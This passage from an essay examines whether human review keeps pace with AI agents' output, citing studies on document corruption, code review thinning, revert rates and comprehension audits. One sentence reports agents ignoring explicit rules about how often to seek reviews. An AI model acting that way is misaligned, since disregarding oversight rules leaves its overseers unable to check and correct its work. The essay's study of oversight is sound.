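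Agents fail at many tasks of this length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would have taken four to eight. Someone has to find out which tasks went wrong, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

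Agents can't be relied on to arrange their own checks either. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents ignored explicit rules about how often to get reviews from AI tools. Using separate software to pause the run at set times would be safer.

Some long runs leave little to read. InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run by Google's Gemini 4 Argon model that produced two accepted changes. The 950-agent DNA search ended with 20 candidates. A biologist quoted by Google DeepMind expects scientists to start their day by reviewing what agents did overnight, which seems realistic if the results are this short. But the two changes wouldn't show whether the agent had done anything else overnight, so a reviewer would still need a log.

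Slowly altered records are harder to catch. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 kinds of work. They paired each edit with its reverse. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back. A perfect model would have restored the original. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

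The errors were sparse but severe, which gives a reviewer who looks in the right place a better chance of noticing one than if the damage had built up evenly. With even damage, each of the 20 edits would have spoiled about 1.4% of what was still correct (0.986^20 ≈ 0.75). A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one would then have seen little wrong, and would have had to check the final version against the original to see that a quarter of the content was damaged.

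These were the leading models of early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Results also varied by document type, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code almost without loss. But the experiment shows why a long window may not help with altered records. If a company keeps backups for 14 days but takes 20 days to discover that an agent has been damaging its accounts, every remaining backup contains some of the damage.

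### Doubling the code at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

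The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not explain all of this increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. The study's main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in a given month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

For reviewers, the total volume mattered more than its cause. The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The changes also got longer, with the median going from 35 lines to 61. The company handled this mainly by moving reviews to AI:

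| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same period as the 3.1-fold increase, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold:

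3.1 × 32% / 11% ≈ 9.

The number of pull requests with a written comment from a person also rose, by about two-thirds. So the staff as a whole did more detailed reviewing, but the amount of code grew much faster. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. We would expect that increase if reviewers were running out of time, although a silent approval can also follow careful reading.

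The reviewers do not seem to have gone easier on code written by AI. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. Human review became thinner across all the company's code.

### What reverts can show about review

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly in the study by He and colleagues. It should have risen if weaker review had let through many more obvious faults. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. This is decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse.

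The revert rate is a much weaker measure of faults that develop slowly. Before a developer reverts a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than write a correction. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in a month. Ten of them crash something the same day, and ten contain quiet faults, such as rounding invoices wrongly. Staff revert only the ten that cause crashes, so the revert rate is 1%. Now suppose reviewers stop reading closely. Automatic tests still keep the number of crashes at ten, but 30 quiet faults get through. The revert rate stays at 1% although the number of quiet faults has tripled.

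He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. In their model of AI use by April 2026, bug fixes per developer increased 2.6-fold while all pull requests increased 1.8-fold. The data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. A stable revert rate could therefore mean that review is good or that it has stopped finding subtle faults.

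### How much people still check

Google DeepMind's safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. According to figures from the report in the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), staff delegated 11.9% of pull requests entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote more than 75% of the production code. A person also checks every change before release.

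This suggests that people are present, but it doesn't show how much they understand. Contributing to a change could mean redesigning it or correcting one line. Silent approvals like those at He and colleagues' company could also satisfy a rule that a person must check everything.

Evidence from other companies is more encouraging. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) describes a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed work records from more than 700 companies up to March 2026. After companies adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23% and the average time from submission to merge rose by 49%. The share of pull requests sent back for corrections almost doubled, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments per pull request. The share of employees who reviewed code grew by 14%.

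These companies held work until someone had read it, so the extra load slowed them down. Reviewers who send back more changes may be seeing worse code, but they are at least finding some of the faults.

Open-source AI projects look more like the company that doubled its output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 across 224 organisations. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines of AI-assisted code as they had per 1,000 lines of code in early 2024, and 46% as many on code with no detected AI use. This is compatible with Chen and Stratton's result, because reviewers can write more comments per pull request but fewer per line if pull requests have grown. Experienced programmers might also need to comment less on cleaner code.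 But the paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", which suggests that some people have largely stopped reading it.

### Making use of a long window

Human oversight is more likely to succeed when the work is slow. A reviewer with three days has time to run the code, ask the colleague who knows that part of the system and look at it again the next morning, which a reviewer with seconds or even a few minutes does not. Finding the fault on the third day prevents the harm just as well as finding it on the first.

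More time doesn't fix the problem if changes always arrive faster than people can read them, though. Suppose a team receives 100 changes a day and can read 40 of them carefully, and each change goes live after three working days. The backlog grows by 60 a day. After two days, 120 changes are waiting, which is three days' work, so the team will only get to a new change as it goes live. Doubling the window to six working days means the team reaches this point after four days instead of two. After that, the company has to delay releases, find more reviewers, produce less code or let some of it through unread.

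People can also fail to use a long window because nothing tells them it has opened. In the tank example, an alarm marks the start of the operator's 38 minutes, but no alarm sounds when someone merges a subtle fault.

The same can happen with slow drift in a plant. Suppose the tank's level gauge reads one percentage point lower each week. After 12 weeks, the alarm set at 80% sounds when the tank is actually 92% full, and the operator has 14 minutes instead of 38. The staff had 12 weeks to notice, but every reading looked normal. Only a comparison with a separate measurement would have exposed the error. Even with plenty of alarms, hours may not be enough. At Milford Haven, operators had about five hours and did not find the closed valve.

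Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to check whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor would choose a piece of AI research or development and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work until they could.

The auditor wouldn't need to examine everything to find a widespread problem. If people failed to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would find at least one failure with a probability of

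1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 99%.

If they failed to understand only 5%, it would take 90 audits to reach the same probability. An audit's meeting alone takes up to about 90 minutes of the team's time, but a company with days before a release could fit that in. Bodkin and colleagues haven't yet tested the method at an AI laboratory, and passing an audit would show that people understood the work, which could still have faults.
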